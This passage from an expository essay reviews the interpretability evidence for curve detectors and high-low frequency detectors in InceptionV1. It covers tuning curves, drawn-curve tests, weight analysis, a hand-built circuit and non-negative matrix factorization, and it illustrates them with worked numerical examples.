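The labels separated cleanly by activation, and at high activations the images were reliably curves. This is good evidence because Cammarata could not see the activations. But he was the only labeller, and he knew which curve the neuron was supposed to detect.

At lower activations, 3b:379 fired for many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, but attribution showed subtle curves in many of them. He had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at similar shapes for a long time. His team suggests that the neuron detects faint curves better than a person does. That may be true, but attribution pictures are weak evidence for it, because the mixed3a neurons with the largest weights to 3b:379 are mostly curve and line detectors themselves.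 A picture built from their activity will tend to look curved regardless of what activated them.

Researchers usually score a detector by its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases it detects. Cammarata's team chose not to report these because recall would depend mostly on labelling errors among the huge number of images that barely activate the neuron.

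Even a few labelling mistakes can make the neuron's recall look much lower than it is. Suppose 3b:379 outputs zero in 89% of cases, and its outputs in the other 11% follow an exponential distribution with mean s. Outputs above 3s then make up about 5% of the cases in which it fires, or 0.55% of all cases. Now suppose that all of these strong responses are to curves and that the neuron misses no curves, but the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the silent cases, or 0.89% of all cases. The neuron's recall would then appear to be only 38%, when it is actually 100%.

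The team instead measured how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. This contribution is x · p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an activation x. Rare, strong activations count for more by this measure than they do in a simple count of cases. In the exponential model, outputs above a level t supply

(1 + t/s) · exp(−t/s)

of the total. The 5% of firings above 3s therefore supply about 20% of the neuron's output.

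By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The team considers the measure conservative, partly because max pooling passes on only the strongest response in a neighbourhood, which makes strong activations matter even more to later layers. They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

That is plausible, but 55% is not high for a neuron named after curves, and it leaves a good deal of room for a second function. That function would have to operate mainly at weak activations, since strong activations reliably indicate curves. Olah and colleagues do not rule out other stimuli that excite the curve detectors, but they think any such stimuli must be rare or have weaker effects.

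### A joint tuning curve for the family

Olah and colleagues recall in their acknowledgements that in 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell challenged the OpenAI team for not using tuning curves and stressed the importance of studying whole families of neurons. The curve study uses a joint tuning curve to study the whole family of curve detectors. The team rotated photographs that strongly excite one detector and plotted the responses of all ten at each angle.

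Each neuron's response was roughly bell-shaped, peaking at its preferred orientation. As one neuron stopped firing, another started. The photographs were originally chosen for only one of the neurons, so rotating them far enough would be unlikely to excite a neighbour unless it detected a rotated version of the same curve.

The neurons' response ranges also overlap. In the photographs of 3b:379, pre-activation fell to around zero when a curve was about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. If the other nine neurons have similar limits, each responds over a range of about 90 degrees, and the ten ranges add up to 900 degrees, or 2.5 times the full circle. A curve at a typical angle would therefore excite two or three neurons, which is enough for coarse coding. The 45-degree figure is approximate, and the average overlap doesn't show whether the neurons are evenly spaced.

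Rotating photographs is also a limited test, because an experimenter can turn a clock but cannot flatten its rim without changing the rest of the picture. The team had to draw curves to vary their shape alone.

### Drawn curves, edges and angles

Physiologists have long used drawn shapes to study curve-selective cells in animals, and Cammarata's team adapted the method. They generated images of curves at many orientations and radii, then plotted a neuron's responses to all the combinations as a heat map.

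Simple drawings raised activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The best ones had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's feature visualisation. A response 24 standard deviations above the mean would almost never occur if activations followed a normal distribution, but it is less extreme with an exponential tail. In the model above, the standard deviation over all cases is about 0.46s, so the best drawings would produce an output of about 11s. Roughly two positions in a million would reach that output, or one position in every 700 or so photographs, since mixed3b has 784 positions per photograph. If the team calculated the standard deviation from outputs after the ReLU, as this estimate assumes, the drawings are unusually clean examples of something that ImageNet does contain.

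The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. On the heat map, the region of strong response is roughly triangular, because tighter curves excite a neuron over a wider range of orientations. An arc of length L and radius R turns through L/R radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through about 29 degrees at a radius of 120 pixels, 57 degrees at 60 pixels and 115 degrees at 30 pixels. A tight curve therefore contains pieces at many different angles (a full circle contains every angle) and can partly match several detectors.

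A straight edge is the limiting case of a curve as its radius goes to infinity. The neurons respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might detect anything with roughly the right orientation and have no particular preference for curves.

The team also tested the neuron with angles made of two straight arms. When they varied the angles' orientation, the heat map of the neuron's responses showed two ridges, one for each arm. Each ridge appeared where an arm lined up with part of the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the ridges met, because there the whole angle looked most like that curve.

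The team then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from angles into curves. The neuron's strongest response increased at every step, and activity filled in the space between the ridges. This is convincing evidence that roundness matters as well as direction, although angles are only one of many alternatives the team could have drawn. Straight edges and angles may also excite the neuron because curves are partly made of short, nearly straight pieces, so their weaker effects do not need a separate explanation.

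In other drawings, the neurons responded similarly whether a shape was an outline or filled in, and whether or not it was coloured. Drawings give more direct evidence than photographs that the neurons respond to curves in general, because the experimenter can change one property at a time. However, these drawings do not cover every kind of curve found in photographs, such as curves partly hidden by shadows or fur.

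Gorton later repeated the drawn-curve test on the same neurons, again reporting responses in standard deviations. Gorton also checked that the network matched the one the OpenAI team had studied, and corrected small errors in the normalisation layers of a widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1. These errors had significantly changed the network's behaviour. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also used drawn curves to show that neurons with hand-set weights respond much like the natural ones.

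Both follow-ups concern InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues also report curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but call the evidence for similar features across networks anecdotal.

### Small changes with large effects

The heat maps also contained thin streaks, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature caused a large change in response. Some barely visible changes altered the activation by several standard deviations. The team therefore describes the curve detectors as fragile. They found the same problem in Gabor neurons as early as conv2d1, so it does not begin with curve detection.

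A curve detector's overall response rises and falls in a bell shape as a curve turns, but its response to a particular drawing can jump when the drawing turns slightly. Averaging over many images would hide these jumps, so a smooth average does not imply that the network's activations change smoothly as one image rotates.

The jumps also limit how precisely later neurons could estimate an angle. If a response changes by 3 standard deviations and the strongest response is 24, the error is one-eighth of the maximum. In the ten-unit model of coarse coding, an error of that size in the unit at 36 degrees would shift the estimated angle of a curve at 10 degrees by about 5 degrees, compared with a precision of half a degree in the noiseless model. Combining the responses of several neurons would help if their errors were independent, but neighbouring detectors share many inputs, so their errors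 may well be correlated.

The drawings varied only orientation and curvature. An image has many thousands of pixel values, and the team expects that adjusting them freely could reveal even more damaging changes. The strongest responses still occur in the expected region, so the fragility does not show that the neurons fail to detect curves. But it does make them less reliable for measuring curves than their average tuning curves suggest.

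### Gaps and double curve detectors

A radial tuning curve is a tuning curve drawn around a circle. The angle gives the orientation of the stimulus and the distance from the centre gives the strength of the response, so each neuron appears as a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation. This makes it easy to see how well a whole family covers the range of orientations.

For the ten curve detectors, the petals leave two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. Gorton repeated the test and confirmed that at some orientations, no neuron in the family responds well. The claim that the ten neurons together cover every orientation is therefore only approximately true.

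Cammarata's team partly explains the gaps by noting that mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, such as neuron 359, which help to fill them. The team did not count these neurons among the ten because each responds to curves at two different orientations instead of one.

Gorton thinks it natural to suspect that double curve detectors are a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Sharing saves neurons, but when a double curve detector fires, the curve could be at either of two angles. The ordinary curve detectors could often resolve this ambiguity. A curve near the edge of one gap would also weakly excite the ordinary detector beside that gap, while a curve at the other angle would excite a different one. In the middle of a wide gap, the ordinary detectors may not help, and a later layer would have to rely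 on other neurons, such as line detectors.

In this layer, some ranges of angles have a dedicated neuron, and others depend on a neuron that also does something else. One can view this as an imperfect set of detectors or, as Fel and colleagues do, as an uneven sampling of a continuous variable.

Researchers chose orientation as the axis on which to arrange these neurons, so Dey and colleagues list it as a tuning dimension found manually. Perfect coverage of that axis would have been strong evidence that orientation alone explains how the curves are divided among the neurons. The actual coverage fits orientation well, but its gaps leave room for other influences, such as which curves are common in photographs or which neurons the layer can share.

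### An unexplained response to perpendicular lines

Curve detectors also respond to small lines that cross the curve at right angles, on both its inner and outer sides. Cammarata's team calls this combing. It is easiest to see in feature visualisations, where the curve appears to have teeth. The effect is slight compared with the response to the curve itself.

Combing also occurs in line detectors and in other shape detectors that depend on lines. The team found it in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places (the Places365 dataset) instead of ImageNet. They also mention weak evidence from a macaque monkey. When researchers used a method similar to feature visualisation on a neuron in its visual area V4, one of the most effective images was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

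The team offers several possible explanations but does not favour any of them:

- Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing may help a curve detector contribute to detecting fur.
- Perpendicular lines may make the curve stand out more clearly from its surroundings.
- Combing may be a side effect of how earlier layers build line and curve detectors.

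Clocks are among the strongest stimuli for 3b:379, which fits the first explanation, but the neuron could be responding only to their round edges. The fur explanation would matter most for the claim of purity, since it would give the curve detectors a second use. It seems less likely to be the full explanation, because combing also appears in networks trained on photographs of places, where recognising animals should be less useful. If combing is a side effect of how the detectors are built, that would explain why it is so common in different shape detectors, but the team had not established this either.

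The team built a prototype that used curve neurons to trace curves in photographs. It separated curves and lines clearly, but combing caused it to add unwanted perpendicular strokes along them.

### Doubts about feature visualisation

Much of the evidence about combing, and some of the evidence for causality and purity, comes from optimised images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to be careful with such images.

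They first altered InceptionV1 so that its feature visualisations would be misleading. They inserted a small classifier that distinguished photographs from optimised images with 99.49% accuracy, and used its output to switch a unit between two behaviours. The unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This shows that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. But it required tampering with the network, which nobody had done to the one the OpenAI team studied.

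Their test of the ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant. They generated feature visualisations for last-layer units, each of which corresponds to one ImageNet category, and ran the images back through the network. If a visualisation represents a category well, it should activate the earlier layers much as photographs from that category do. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored around 0.

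Mixed3b lies in that part of the network, but the test does not show that visualisations of mixed3b neurons are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues used images optimised for whole categories, such as cats or airplanes, which must excite a unit many layers later. A mixed3b neuron is only a few layers from the pixels and responds to a much simpler pattern. A closer test would compare the mixed3a activations produced by an optimised curve with those produced by photographs of curves. The attribution experiment is somewhat reassuring because it starts with activations from real photographs, but it also uses feature visualisation to display them.

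Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on what a maximum can reveal. Suppose someone knows only the images that give a function f its highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, along with those values. Guessing the midpoint for every other image guarantees an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

For neural networks in general, no method that predicts from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint. For every function, there is another with the same extremes on which the method does at least as badly as the midpoint guess. The theorem concerns the worst error on any single image, so it does not mean that visualisations are useless in typical cases. It also applies only when the extremes are the only information available.

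Cammarata's team had the same concern about weak activations, so they sampled photographs at every level. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always to combine it with other methods, such as examining photographs. They warn that a determined adversary can manipulate evidence from photographs too.

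The argument that curves cause the response does not depend on optimised images. A drawn curve on a plain background contains no clock, wheel or other object that might explain the response, and rotating it changes the response as expected. This addresses the concern about correlated objects more directly than an optimised image does. The joint and radial tuning curves do not use feature visualisation either, so the evidence for the family, including its gaps, holds without it.

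The claim that these neurons detect only curves is harder to defend without the evidence in the network's weights. Testing a neuron on more drawn curves cannot reveal a second function, because that function would involve something other than curves. Feature visualisation with varied images searches more broadly, but it targets strong responses and can miss weak ones. Apart from the weights, the best test is the set of 800 photographs that Cammarata labelled, which covers only one of the ten neurons.

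## How the curve detectors are wired from earlier layers

The main inputs to the mixed3b curve detectors are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in mixed3a. The curve detectors also have many smaller weights from other neurons, whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand. Incoming weights show how a neuron produces its response, and they may also reveal a second function that tests with photographs and drawings missed. Olah and colleagues examined the curve detectors' weights and found nothing to suggest a second cause of firing.

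Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. A curve detector has a 5×5 patch of weights from each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or 6,400 weights. Suppose a clear curve adds 1 to the pre-activation, and 200 poorly understood inputs each add or subtract 0.05. If these inputs vary independently, their sum is typically about 0.7 in either direction (0.05 × √200). Effects of that size could explain some of 3b:379's weak responses to photographs in which Cammarata saw no curve. The weights are therefore better evidence against one strong second function than against many weak influences.

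### Curve neurons in four layers

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a network's weights to program code and its neurons to variables. Understanding the code requires knowing what the variables stand for, and each variable depends on earlier ones. Understanding the mixed3b curve detectors this way therefore requires starting with the layers before them.

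InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers. Radial tuning curves show that those in the early layers also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Cammarata's team calls this second response an echo.

| Layer | Curve neurons | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | concentric curves, combed edges | yes |
| mixed3a | early curve detectors | yes |
| mixed3b | the ten curve detectors | no |
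| mixed4a | curves tied to objects, such as cup rims | at least one neuron has responses at two other angles |

The concentric curve neurons in conv2d2 respond to several small arcs nested inside one another, all facing the same way. The team believes these neurons help later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and their input to later curve detectors partly explains why those detectors also respond to perpendicular lines.

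Combing may have begun as a convenient way to build a line detector that ignores textures of parallel stripes. Negative weights from parallel lines would do this, but a strong texture could then overwhelm everything else. The team suggests that the line detector instead has a positive weight from a neuron that responds to perpendicular lines, and that parallel lines inhibit that neuron. If the neuron outputs max(0, p − q), where p is its excitation and q is the inhibition from parallel lines, the stripes can never reduce its output by more than p. This limits the inhibition and also gives the line detector a slight preference for perpendicular lines. Edge detectors in conv2d1 do have negative weights from conv2d0 filters perpendicular to them, as this explanation requires, but the team offers it only as a possibility.

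Echoes probably arise because a short arc is almost straight, so a small arch and a small bowl consist of nearly the same edges. Early detectors with small windows receive little other information that could distinguish the two shapes.

By mixed4a, it becomes hard to tell whether a neuron detects a curve or an object. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata's team thinks it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted rim contains curves facing several ways, which may explain the extra responses. The team uses this neuron as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be.

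### From early curves to full curves

The weights from a mixed3a curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector of the same orientation cover a 5×5 patch. They are positive along an arc and zero or slightly negative around it, so the mixed3b neuron adds up the mixed3a detector's outputs along the arc. It responds strongly when several detections fall on the arc, but not when the same detections are scattered across the patch.

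Olah and colleagues report that every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar orientations is connected by positive weights along an arc, and every pair with opposing orientations by negative weights along the same arc. When the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger at one end of the arc.

The geometry of a curve explains this last detail. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart in the photograph, so the outermost positions in a five-cell window are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 31 degrees. An early detector turned slightly clockwise therefore matches the curve better at one end than at the other, and its weights are larger at the end it matches better.

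### How the echo disappears

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how negative weights can remove an echo. Four early detectors, 90 degrees apart, respond to a curve at 0 degrees. Each later detector has no bias and weights the early detector of its own orientation by +1 and the opposite one by −0.5.

| Orientation | Early response | Calculation | Pre-activation | Output after ReLU |
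|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90° | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 180° | 0.4 (echo) | 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The later detector at 180 degrees still receives the echo of 0.4, but the main response subtracts 0.5 from it, and the ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The main response loses only 0.2 because the echo that inhibits it is weak.

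Inhibition from the opposite detector works for curves of any strength because it grows in proportion to the curve's strength. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would also remove this echo, but it would leave half of the 0.8 echo from a curve twice as strong. With these weights, the inhibition removes the echo completely if the echo is at most half as strong as the main response.

The calculation also fits the finding that curves facing the wrong way lowered the pre-activation of 3b:379 more than photographs with no curve did. In the example, an image without curves would give the detector at 180 degrees a pre-activation of 0, and a curve facing the wrong way would give it −0.1.

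### How exactly the weights rotate

If the mixed3b neurons are rotated copies of one detector, their weights should be rotated copies too. Let W_ij(Δ) be the weight from early detector i to later detector j at position Δ in the window. Turning everything by the same angle should leave the weights unchanged:

W_T(i)T(j)(RΔ) = W_ij(Δ)

T replaces each neuron with the one whose preferred orientation is rotated by that angle, and R rotates the position in the window. The weight then depends only on the relationship between the two neurons, not on their absolute orientations.

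This symmetry makes the circuit much simpler to describe. Two families of ten neurons have 100 patches of weights between them. With exact symmetry, ten patches would be enough, one for each difference in angle. An arc is also its own mirror image, so the patch for 36 degrees clockwise, for example, should mirror the patch for 36 degrees anticlockwise, which leaves six patches to learn.

The published diagram of the curve circuit shows the general pattern well, with weights that rotate with the neurons, but it is a poor guide to how closely all ten neurons follow that pattern. Olah and colleagues drew it with four neurons they had picked for clean weights. These are about 90 degrees apart, although no two detectors in an evenly spaced ring of ten would be exactly 90 degrees apart. A quarter turn is the easiest case for a square window, because it fits a 5×5 grid exactly onto itself. A 36-degree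 turn does not, so ten evenly spaced detectors could not have exactly rotated weights even if training favoured them.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they imposed the symmetry. Half of its neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. Its accuracy was very low because they had not tried to tune it, but its version of mixed3b still developed curve detectors and counterparts of several other rotated families, including detectors of object boundaries and of fur parting in a particular direction.

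The researchers regard this as a successful prediction, since it would have been worrying if the families they had sorted by eye had no counterpart in a network with exact rotated copies. The result supports their view that the curve family is a set of approximate rotated copies, but it doesn't measure how far the curve detectors in the original network depart from exact copies. To measure that directly, one could rotate all the weight patches to a common angle, average them, and calculate how much of each patch the average explains.

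### Building the circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata's team also tested its account of the circuit by building a small network from scratch and setting the weights by hand instead of training them. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, reports that one author chose the weights without looking at the original network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program.

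The construction follows the order in which shapes develop in InceptionV1. Gabor filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and those into full curves. At each step, the simpler shapes have positive weights along the tangent of the shape they form.

The hand-built network has about 50,000 parameters, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The ten natural curve detectors have 64,000 incoming weights from mixed3a alone, counting every weight in each 5×5 patch. A short program can set so many weights because they follow a rule. The newsletter estimates that symmetry between rotated neurons reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

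The artificial curve detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. However, colours and textures, which a curve detector should ignore, disrupted the artificial neurons in a way that they did not disrupt the natural ones.

Working without the original weights is a demanding test of understanding, because copying them could have reproduced the behaviour without explaining it. Still, the team had already studied the natural neurons at length, and the design is best suited to drawn curves. The comparison shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves on a plain background. The difference with colour and texture suggests that some of the natural network's other weights help with photographs, and these may include part of the long tail that Olah and colleagues had not explained.

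A harder test would replace the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones and measure how well the later layers still work. Matching responses to drawings cannot show this, because later neurons may depend on details that the drawings do not reveal. Olah describes a similar kind of intervention on a different neuron family. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. Unlike a comparison of tuning curves alone, this result connects a neuron to the network's final answers.

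### From curves to circles

The next layers combine curves into more complex shapes, including spirals and three-dimensional forms. Circle detectors are the easiest to follow. A circle detector has positive weights from upward-bulging curves above its centre, from right-bulging curves to the right of it, and so on in a ring. These weights cover every orientation in the family, so the detector responds the same way however the image is rotated.

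A second kind of neuron, which Olah's team calls an evolute detector, uses the same curves in the opposite places. It responds to curves that face away from the middle, like brackets placed back to back. Its weights favour downward-bulging curves above the centre and upward-bulging curves below it. The circle and evolute detectors can differ in this way only because curve detectors signal a curve's orientation as well as its presence.

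Olah and colleagues found this pattern at three sizes:

- Curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a.
- Curves in mixed3a form medium evolutes in mixed3b.
- Curves in mixed3b form large circles and large evolutes in mixed4a.

Echoes would make circles and evolutes harder to tell apart. Leaving aside responses from the neighbouring orientations, suppose a circle detector adds up one curve detector on each of four sides. With the early responses from the worked example, the total is 4 for a circle and 1.6 for an evolute, because each of the evolute's curves produces an echo. After the next layer removes the echoes, the totals are 3.2 and 0.

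The network evidently tolerates some echo, since small circles and medium evolutes both receive input from layers that have it. A later neuron could cancel the echo by giving negative weights to curves facing the wrong way, but each such neuron would need its own cancelling weights. Removing the echo once, in mixed3b, gives every mixed4a neuron that uses curves a cleaner signal.

### Separate neurons or positions on a loop

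Circle detectors use the curve detectors in the way the curve detectors' tuning suggests, so the curve detectors are not irrelevant by-products of training. This does not settle whether the next layer uses the ten curve detectors as separate units or as samples of one continuous loop of orientations.

Several early curve detectors with similar orientations excite each later curve detector. These weights are at least as consistent with the later detectors reading from the loop as with their reading from separate units.

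An equivalent description of the four-neuron example uses harmonics, which are components that repeat a whole number of times per full turn. The early responses of 1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are the sum of three harmonics, and the weights multiply each one by a fixed amount.

| Component | Size before | Multiplied by | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| repeats once per turn | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
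| repeats twice per turn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

At 0 degrees the components add up to 0.8, and at 180 degrees they add up to 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, as before. An echo comes from the component that repeats twice per turn, because it has the same value at opposite angles. In this description, the weights strengthen the part of the signal that distinguishes an arch from a bowl and weaken the rest. The weights are equally consistent with both descriptions.

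The ReLU does depend on the individual neurons. It sets the −0.1 at 180 degrees to zero and leaves the three positive responses unchanged. It cannot act on a single harmonic in this way, because each harmonic is spread across all four neurons. The wiring therefore gives some support to the claim that the neurons are units of computation, but that support comes from the ReLU, which is applied after the weighted sum.

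In mixed3b, curve detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. With the branches stacked in their usual order, these are neurons 320 to 415, including 3b:379 and the double curve detector 359. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a also contains many of that layer's curve neurons, and Cammarata's team thinks it specialises in three-dimensional geometry. *Branch Specialization* (2021) examines these larger structures, whereas most earlier articles in the Distill series examined much smaller ones. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later studied branch specialisation in the network's later layers.

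Curve detectors may be concentrated in the 5×5 branch partly because a larger window helps detect an arc. Another reason may be that neurons in a branch share their inputs. The 1×1 convolution before the 5×5 one reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32 mixtures, and once some of these carry information about curves, other curve detectors in the branch can reuse them and need few new ones.

A 1×1 convolution combines the early curve detectors' outputs into 32 channels before they reach the mixed3b curve detectors. The 5×5 patches combine the weights of this convolution and the next, so they don't show what each channel carries. If some channels each carried mainly one early curve detector's output, the network would be passing those neurons on as units. If instead a few channels carried broad mixtures that varied smoothly around the circle of orientations, it would be passing on something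 closer to coordinates on that circle. Examining the weights of the 1×1 convolution could help distinguish these cases.

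## High-low frequency detectors: neurons tuned to the direction of a texture change

Curve detectors get much of their orientation tuning from earlier neurons that already respond to lines and curves at particular angles. High-low frequency detectors, a family of fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, are tuned to direction even though most of their inputs are not. Each responds where a fine texture on one side meets a coarse or blurred one on the other. The Distill team found them unexpectedly while cataloguing the early layers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that the family was a useful test of the team's methods, which might have worked only for features that people find intuitive, such as curves.

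Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats per unit of distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05. Fur, mesh and small print contain a lot of high frequencies. Blurring an image removes these and leaves the low frequencies.

Differences in blur are common in photographs. Entezari and Bair (2019), who had already described "blur-contrast boundary units", listed out-of-focus objects, cast shadows, smooth shading, haze and motion among the causes. They suggested that these units help separate the objects in a photograph, and predicted that the visual cortex might contain them too.

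### Testing the fifteen neurons

The Distill team began with feature visualisation. The optimised images for every neuron in the family had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even when the team added a term to the objective that rewarded varied images.

The photographs that most excited one of the neurons, 3a:136, often showed a sharp, textured object, such as a microphone's mesh or a hummingbird's head feathers, in front of a blurred background. In others, which had no such background, the neuron fired where an MP3 player's brushed metal met its shiny screen, or for the text of a watermark. A change of texture can therefore excite the neuron without an object boundary, so the team distinguishes these neurons from boundary detectors.

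To measure the tuning curves, the team drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other, then rotated them. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the orientation tuning did not depend on one arbitrary choice of textures. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full 360 degrees. Half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, so orientations 180 degrees apart are different. The team does not claim that the neurons' preferred orientations are evenly spaced.

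### Making direction out of unoriented inputs

A high-low frequency detector could become tuned to a direction in two ways. It could add up smaller detectors of the same kind of texture change, much as a curve detector adds up smaller curves. Or it could take neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of angle and weight them differently on its two sides.

The weights from conv2d2 mostly support the second explanation. For neuron 3a:110, most of the strong inputs either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. These inputs form two groups, one responding to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. The same two groups supply the strongest weights to the other detectors in the family, with the spatial pattern rotated to a different angle for each detector.

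A simplified detector with invented weights shows how this produces a direction. The detector has a 3×3 window and receives two signals at each position: H for fine texture and L for coarse texture, with L = 1 − H. Its weights for H are

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +2 | 0 | −2 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 |

and its weights for L are the same numbers with opposite signs. The 1-2-1 columns come from the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images, which the team noticed that the real weights resemble.

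If the texture in the window is all fine or all coarse, the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. If the left is fine and the right is coarse, H and L each contribute 4. The bias is −4. The table gives the results as this boundary rotates, counting positions on the boundary as half fine and half coarse.

| Turn of the boundary | Weighted sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
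| 0° | 8 | 4 |
| 45° | 6 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −6 | 0 |
| 180° | −8 | 0 |

Neither H nor L carries any information about angle at a single position. The tuning comes entirely from how the detector's weights for H and L are arranged in space. Inhibition also matters because a detector that only added up fine texture on its left would fire for a uniform sheet of fur.

In Olah and colleagues' classification of circuits, this is the simplest way to build a rotated family, because every detector uses the same input groups, whereas in the curve circuit the inputs rotate too.

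At least one input is an exception. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 detects a contrast between textures and already has a spatial structure. If detector 3a:70 used that structure, its weights from neuron 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies. Instead, they resemble its weights from the fine-texture group. The team suspects that neuron 181 responds more strongly to high frequencies.

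### Factorizing the weights

The team checked the two groups with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler patterns. Let W_ij(Δ) be the weight from conv2d2 neuron i to detector j at position Δ in the window. With two factors, the approximation is

W_ij(Δ) ≈ h_i · S_j(Δ) + l_i · T_j(Δ), with h_i ≥ 0 and l_i ≥ 0

The number h_i measures how strongly neuron i belongs to the high-frequency factor, and l_i measures the same for the low-frequency factor. S_j and T_j are maps of where detector j responds to each factor. The team let these maps contain negative numbers, so their version is one-sided, meaning that only h_i and l_i have to be non-negative.

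Fifteen detectors with 3×3 windows on 192 channels have 25,920 weights. The two factors need only 654 numbers (384 for h and l, and 270 for the maps), about a fortieth as many. The team judged the result by feature visualisations and tuning curves. Also reporting the share of the original weights that the two factors reproduce would show how much this simplification leaves out.

Images optimised for one factor showed a generic fine pattern, and images optimised for the other showed a generic coarse one. To check that the factors did not depend on particular patterns, the team drew images with a single texture, varying its frequency and angle. The angle had little effect on either factor. Averaged over all angles, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. The high-frequency factor also responded slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may be why these colours appear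 on the fine side of the detectors' feature visualisations.

InceptionV1's design may have made the factors unusually clean. Between conv2d2 and these detectors, a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels, then a 3×3 convolution arranges the mixtures in space. The factorization has almost the same structure, which makes a few shared mixtures easier to find. But the design doesn't force there to be only two factors, because the 1×1 convolution in Szegedy and colleagues' network passes on 96 mixtures. The team also recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor from other networks without this 1×1 bottleneck.

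I would not lean heavily on the number two, however.

 The team found the two spatial maps to be very nearly opposites, so that T_j ≈ −S_j. In that case

W_ij(Δ) ≈ (h_i − l_i) · S_j(Δ)

and a single factor would do, if its membership numbers could be negative. The rule against negative numbers splits one scale, running from coarse to fine, into two. The same suspicion falls on sparse autoencoders, whose latents also cannot be negative. Here the split does match something in the network, because different conv2d2 neurons respond to fine and coarse textures. But those neurons have non-negative outputs too, so a layer of them could hardly represent the scale in any other way.

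### A full circle that later neurons read as half

The high-low frequency detectors contribute to many kinds of neuron in mixed3b, including detectors of bumps, lines, curves and textures. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the largest overall weights from the family (measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights), eight help detect boundaries. The significance of that number depends on how common boundary detectors are in the layer, but the weights themselves also make sense for detecting boundaries.

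Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries between objects. It has positive weights along a vertical line from neurons that detect a texture change across that line, whichever side has the finer texture. It also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Neuron 3b:314, a double boundary detector, has negative weights from texture-change detectors in places where the object should continue unbroken.

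The weights from detectors facing opposite ways are similar in all four boundary neurons that the team illustrates. Ignoring polarity makes sense here, because an object has an edge whether it is furrier or smoother than its background. In the simplified model, a boundary neuron would add the outputs of two opposite detectors:

| Turn of the boundary | First detector | Opposite detector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
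| 0° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 45° | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 180° | 0 | 4 | 4 |

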